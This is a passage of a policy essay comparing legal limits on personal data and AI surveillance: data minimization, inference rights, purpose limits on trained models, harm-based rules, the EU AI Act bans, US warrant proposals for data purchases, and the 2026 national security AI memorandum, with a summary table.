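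AI developers also spend heavily on computing and staff. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that computing hardware made up roughly half to two thirds of the cost of developing several leading models, including GPT-4, and that staff made up most of the rest. These shares can understate the importance of data, because a platform may get data from its users for little more than the cost of storing it. But OpenAI built GPT-4 without owning a search engine, a social network or an email service. Google and Meta had far more personal data, but neither had released a better model when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

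This suggests that personal data matter less than computing power and skilled staff for building a general-purpose model. They matter more once someone uses the model to predict or influence particular people, because that requires facts about those people. Even a strict minimization rule would therefore leave a large AI company with most of what it needs to build the best model, but could limit how the company uses that model on its own users.

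Large companies also have power over how AI reaches people. The Bundeskartellamt's *Review of 2024* describes them as present in almost every part of the AI business, from data and cloud computing to models. Meta, for example, banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and later let them back for a fee. Excluding them did not require any personal data. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms for up to three years while it investigates.

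### Market share and power over people

A company's market share is a poor measure of its power over people. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) cites a 2014 warning from the EU's data protection supervisor that the power a company gets from the personal data it holds is hard to measure with ordinary sales figures.

Suppose ten brokers each have a tenth of the market and each hold the same location records on everyone in a city. The concentration index is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for a single broker. But a government that wants the records needs only one broker to sell them. If each broker independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the government has a 50% chance of getting the records from a single broker and a 99.9% chance of getting them from at least one of ten. A single holder can also cut off everyone's access, as Google did when it moved Location History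 onto users' phones. However, a single company with records on everyone has a great deal of power itself, and a government that controls that company needs no other source.

In the GDPR's first week, Google's share of all the links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. But the proportion of websites that used Google Analytics, its visitor-counting service, fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and the proportion that used Facebook's tools fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Both companies and most of their competitors could observe people on fewer websites. For someone worried about surveillance, that was an improvement while it lasted, even though the market had become more concentrated.

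Competition law can have the opposite effect. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google's parent, Alphabet, to share data on what people search for and click on with rival search engines, after anonymising the searcher's data. In spring 2026 the Commission proposed detailed terms for this sharing. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, replied that the GDPR still applies to other people's personal data in these records, which could include the name of someone a user looked up. She also asked the Commission to monitor closely how well the measures work. Bologa (2026), in *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, sees a conflict between opening up technology markets and protecting privacy. The Commission and the board planned to issue joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR by the end of 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

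The anonymisation has to be good, because an AI agent has already identified 10 of 40 selected AOL users from their search histories. If the anonymisation fails, Google may lose some of its lead in search, but a government will be able to demand people's searches from more companies.

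## Which other legal limits cover what minimization misses?

Data minimization limits which records a company or state holds. It does much less to limit the conclusions they draw from those records, the models they train before deleting the records, or the data they buy. Scholars and legislators have proposed other rules to cover these gaps, and a few are already law. Most of these rules restrict what an organisation may do with data, so they work only if outsiders can find out what it does.

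### A right to reasonable inferences

The GDPR treats an inference about an identifiable person as personal data, but gives people few ways to contest one. A bank customer can correct a wrong address, but it is harder to correct a score that predicts default, because nobody can yet prove the prediction false. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a new right for such cases. It would cover "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions.

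Before relying on such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why the inference is relevant to the decision. It would also have to show that the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

The Austrian postal company used an algorithm to estimate from social and demographic data which party people were likely to favour, and sold the results for targeted advertising. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right might have prevented this, because the company would have had to defend its estimates before selling them. The Austrian regulator fined the company €18 million in 2019, but a court threw out the fine the next year because the regulator had not identified a responsible individual, the same defect that initially defeated the case against Deutsche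 Wohnen. A man upset by the party the company had assigned to him sued for damages. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that he would have to prove actual harm, though it need not be serious.

The Court of Justice has since moved slightly closer to their view. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so the GDPR's safeguards for such decisions apply.

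The accuracy requirement offers less protection against concentrated power as models improve. The polling company's inference that Boris supports the opposition was 90% reliable, and a better model would pass the statistical test more easily. A regulator or court could then block the inference only by judging the data or the purpose unacceptable. People also can't challenge inferences they never hear about, and a ministry that keeps a list of likely opponents will not tell them. The right would therefore work best against banks, insurers and employers, whose decisions people notice.

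### Purpose limits for trained models

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise depression from recordings of patients' voices. The patients agreed to medical research. The hospital then anonymises or deletes the recordings and sells the model to a company that screens job applicants by telephone. If the model itself contains no personal data, the patients' agreement does not limit how the buyer uses it.

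*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, addresses this gap by proposing to apply purpose limitation to models as well as data. Anyone who trains a model would have to state its purpose, and the model could be used only for that purpose, even if its training data were anonymous. The paper lists insurance scoring and the screening of job applicants among the harmful ways to reuse a model.

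The existing duty has a weakness here because it lets organisations reuse data for scientific research, as Finck and Biega note in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*. That exception makes sense for a study that produces a published finding, but it is riskier when the study produces a tool that somebody can use on new people.

American intelligence law has a similar gap. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, and the guidelines under it assume that information comes in separate units that an agency can tag, query and delete. Feldman (2026) objects in *The Collection Fallacy* that a model stores patterns from its training data as statistical weights, not as records. If an agency tagged a record "counterterrorism only" and then trained a model on it, the tag would not carry over to the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's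 rule would in effect apply the tag's restriction to the model itself.

The rule suits the hospital's model, which does one job. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer can truthfully name almost any purpose, and the skill that lets the model summarise a complaint also lets it guess the writer's politics. The developer could forbid some uses, but a regulator would need access to the customer's prompts to check whether the customer complied. With an open-weight model, even the developer can't see those prompts.

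### Rules based on harm

Many privacy laws give extra protection to data on sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that this is a mistake because ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts. For example, a magazine subscription can reveal a political view, and a shopping list can reveal a pregnancy. If the law counts all data that support such inferences as sensitive, it covers nearly all data, but if it counts only explicit statements, companies can infer the rest. Solove would instead regulate data according to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring them.

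His argument fits what AI can already do, such as inferring a person's religion from their travel history. A law that protects a data field labelled "religion" does little to prevent that inference, but a rule against denying someone a job because of their religion applies however the employer found out.

The United States has had a law partly of this kind since 1970. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows companies to supply reports on consumers only for certain purposes, such as lending, insurance and employment, and requires reasonable procedures to keep the reports accurate. Regulators and individuals can both sue. But under a law based on harm, courts have to decide when the harm begins. The credit bureau TransUnion had marked thousands of people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, often because they shared a name with someone on it. In 2021 the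 US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 members of the class action whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the court said they had suffered no concrete harm.

A secret list of a government's opponents does no visible harm until somebody uses it, and by then the courts may no longer be able to help. Solove's approach covers risk as well as actual harm, so a legislature could ban such a list in advance. But the legislature would have to predict the danger, which is easier for a known problem such as unfair lending than for the plans of a future government.

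### The EU's bans

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that builds a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The act also bans systems that infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation from their face or other biometric data, with an exception for some police work.

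The Act also allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

These rules avoid the argument over what is "necessary", but their definitions are narrow. The scraping ban closely matches Clearview's method but covers faces, not the text of people's posts. The ban on inferring politics likewise applies to software that analyzes a face. A program that infers someone's politics from their comments uses no biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover it. Staab and colleagues' experiment with Reddit comments would fall outside both bans.

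A case in Hungary shows why the AI Act's distinction between live and later facial recognition matters. In March 2025, the Hungarian parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a banned march is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes, so the Act doesn't let police use live facial recognition to identify marchers. But comparing photographs with a database afterwards may not count as live, and the Act regulates later searches without banning them. Digital rights groups argued that the Hungarian system was fast enough to count as live. More than 100,000 people marched in June, and the police then announced that they would not punish participants, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

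The bans have been enforced too little to judge how well they work. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but many governments missed the deadline to appoint those authorities. Each country also decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. Clearview has left much smaller fines unpaid, so a higher maximum may not change its behaviour.

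The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. It does apply if a police force also uses such a system against ordinary crime. An intelligence service that doesn't share its system remains exempt, so the Act's bans don't apply where a government is most secretive.

### A warrant for purchases

In the United States, the most direct proposal is to stop agencies from buying data they would need a warrant to demand. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would do this for certain sensitive data. An agency would have to persuade a judge before getting it, and courts would enforce the rule. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but Just Security reports that the Senate did not take it up.

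In 2015, Congress banned agencies from collecting Americans' records in bulk under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was gathering records of their phone calls. The law did not mention buying data, and the privacy lawyer Scott (2026) argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that agencies' purchases now undermine the ban.

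The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which senators and representatives of both parties introduced in March 2026, would close two gaps. Demand Progress, a campaign group that supports the bill, says it would ban the government from buying Americans' private calls, texts and emails from data brokers. It would also require a warrant to search for Americans in communications collected under Section 702 of FISA. U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) lists limits on retention among its sections, so the bill combines a rule on access with a form of storage limitation. A rival bill, the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would also require a court order before agencies buy certain data, according to Modern Action's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026*.

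#### Why Section 702 matters for purchases

Section 702 lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, and when a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too. Congress has to renew the power every few years. Supporters of a purchase ban hope to attach it to a renewal, because a bill on its own can fail in the Senate, as the one in 2024 did.

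Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had voted down a short extension by 218 to 198 the day before, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). Collection continued because a court had approved a one-year certification in March, which the agencies can rely on until 17 March 2027.

The Democrats' victories in both houses in November improved the prospects for reform. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to renew Section 702 before the new members arrive because he expects "a very different 702" next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who sponsors the reform bill, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Some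 members of Congress planned to put the renewal into the annual defence bill. By 18 November, the negotiators had not decided whether to include it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

If the defence bill renews Section 702 without changes, reformers will lose their best opportunity for some time. If it doesn't, they will have more votes next year, but President Trump has asked for a renewal and could veto one he dislikes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, and the purchase ban got only 52% of the votes cast in the House in 2024. A president who believes the country needs Section 702 might still accept a ban to get it back. The government has a serious argument for the power, since by its own account more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it.

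A warrant rule would still protect only Americans and people in the United States, and it may be hard to apply to AI. A traditional search starts with a name or a phone number, so it is clear whose data the officer wants. If an analyst instead asks a model which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest, the query names nobody, and whether it needs a warrant would depend on how the law defines a search.

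Agencies rarely disclose their data purchases, so it is hard to know how much a ban would change. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement agencies report what they buy and how they use it. A reporting rule would be weaker than a warrant requirement but easier to pass, and without one nobody could check whether the agencies obeyed a ban.

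### The June 2026 memorandum

Until June 2026, US security agencies had to follow a framework that listed forbidden uses of AI, which President Biden had issued with National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. The framework relied almost entirely on the agencies to supervise themselves and left them much discretion, as Just Security points out. But it did restrict inferring people's political views, a practice that US privacy law mostly ignores.

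On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced both documents with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration justified the change by saying the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The new one requires agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and ensure that no supplier can block their use, which rules out the kind of contract limit Anthropic wanted.

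The new memorandum forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and requires them to respect the Constitution and privacy laws. These provisions add little, since agencies already had to obey the law, and the Pentagon considers buying location data lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticizes the memorandum for giving agencies little information on how to protect rights in practice. Nobody can sue under the memorandum, because its last section states that it creates no enforceable rights.

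The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a more detailed policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. No public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The memorandum does not require officials to publish the policy, so agencies may already be following rules that outsiders cannot read.

### Deleted records and rules on use

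The end of the Biden framework illustrates the main argument for minimization over rules on use. The framework lasted about 19 months and ended with one signature, but agencies still had any data they had held under its restrictions. If they had deleted the data instead, the new president would have had to collect them again.

Suppose, for example, that one transit operator keeps journey records for five years under a rule that only staff handling fare disputes may look at them, and another deletes its records after eight weeks. A new government abolishes both rules on its first day. It immediately gets five years of records from the first operator but only eight weeks from the second. It would have to wait just over four years and ten months to build up five years of records from the second.

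This argument is strongest against rules that a president or minister can change alone. Changing a statute takes longer, though Europol's allies needed less than six months to do it. The 1976 law on American tax records still restrained the immigration authorities in 2025, because the administration had not persuaded Congress to repeal it. The duty to delete is also a rule, and a new government can abolish it as quickly as any other, though it cannot recover data that have already been deleted.

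#### How fast can a government collect the data again?

A government may not need five years of travel records. The European Commission's 2011 evaluation found that police mostly ask for phone records from the past six months. If travel records are similar, then after about four months the new government would have most of what its police normally ask for.

AI and cheap storage also make it faster to build a store of personal data from nothing. The US National Security Agency's SOMALGET programme recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security. A state with that ability would have a month of calls a month after starting. During the Vietnam war, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the cost Lermen and colleagues reported, an AI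 agent could try to identify the people behind 100,000 online accounts for at most $400,000, using only their public posts.

Once old records are deleted, a new government cannot easily reconstruct how people behaved before they had reason to fear it. Someone who went to opposition meetings when they were legal may stay home once the government starts recording who attends, so the new records would not identify them as the old ones would have. Deletion therefore protects people best against a search for existing opponents, and much less against surveillance of what they do next.

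#### What deletion costs

Rules on how data may be used leave it available for research. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues used Danish registers to follow 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, and found that those vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella were no more likely to develop autism than those who weren't. The study was possible because Denmark had kept records of each child's vaccinations and diagnoses for years in a form researchers could link. If the health service had deleted them as soon as each child's treatment ended, parents would have had weaker evidence that the vaccine was safe.

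The GDPR's research exception allows such archives, so current minimization rules would not have prevented the study. But the exception also leaves a very detailed register for any later government to use. Protection for such records has to come mainly from rules on how they are used, and a statute that judges can enforce protects them better than a memorandum does.

Rules on use can change what agencies do with the data they keep. In 2024 Congress wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches of Section 702 data. The bureau's searches for Americans had already been falling, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office described as a slight increase, but were still 94% below the 2022 figure even though the agencies kept collecting data. But the public knows these numbers only because the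 government counts its own searches and publishes the totals, whereas an inspector can check directly whether records have been deleted.

The table compares the rules in four cases. "Proposed" means that the rule is not yet law.

| Rule | A company profiles its users | Police search a merged database | An agency buys data | A model infers traits from public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | Leaves less to profile | Removes old records, with wide exceptions for police | Helps only if the seller deleted the data first | Little effect |
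| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | Company must justify important inferences | Little help if the search is secret | Does not stop the purchase | Covers important decisions about a known person |
| Purpose limits on models (proposed) | Stops reuse of a model built for another job | Restricts the model, not the database | Does not stop the purchase | Hard to apply to general-purpose models |
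| Rules based on harm | Can forbid harmful uses | Depends on what the legislature foresaw | Can forbid some uses afterwards | Applies whatever the source of the data |
| AI Act bans | Covers a few uses, such as inferring politics from faces | Restricts live face recognition | No effect | Covers faces, not text |
| Warrant for purchases (proposed in the US) | No effect | Reform bills add a warrant for Section 702 searches only | Requires a judge's approval for certain data | Little effect, since anyone can read the posts |
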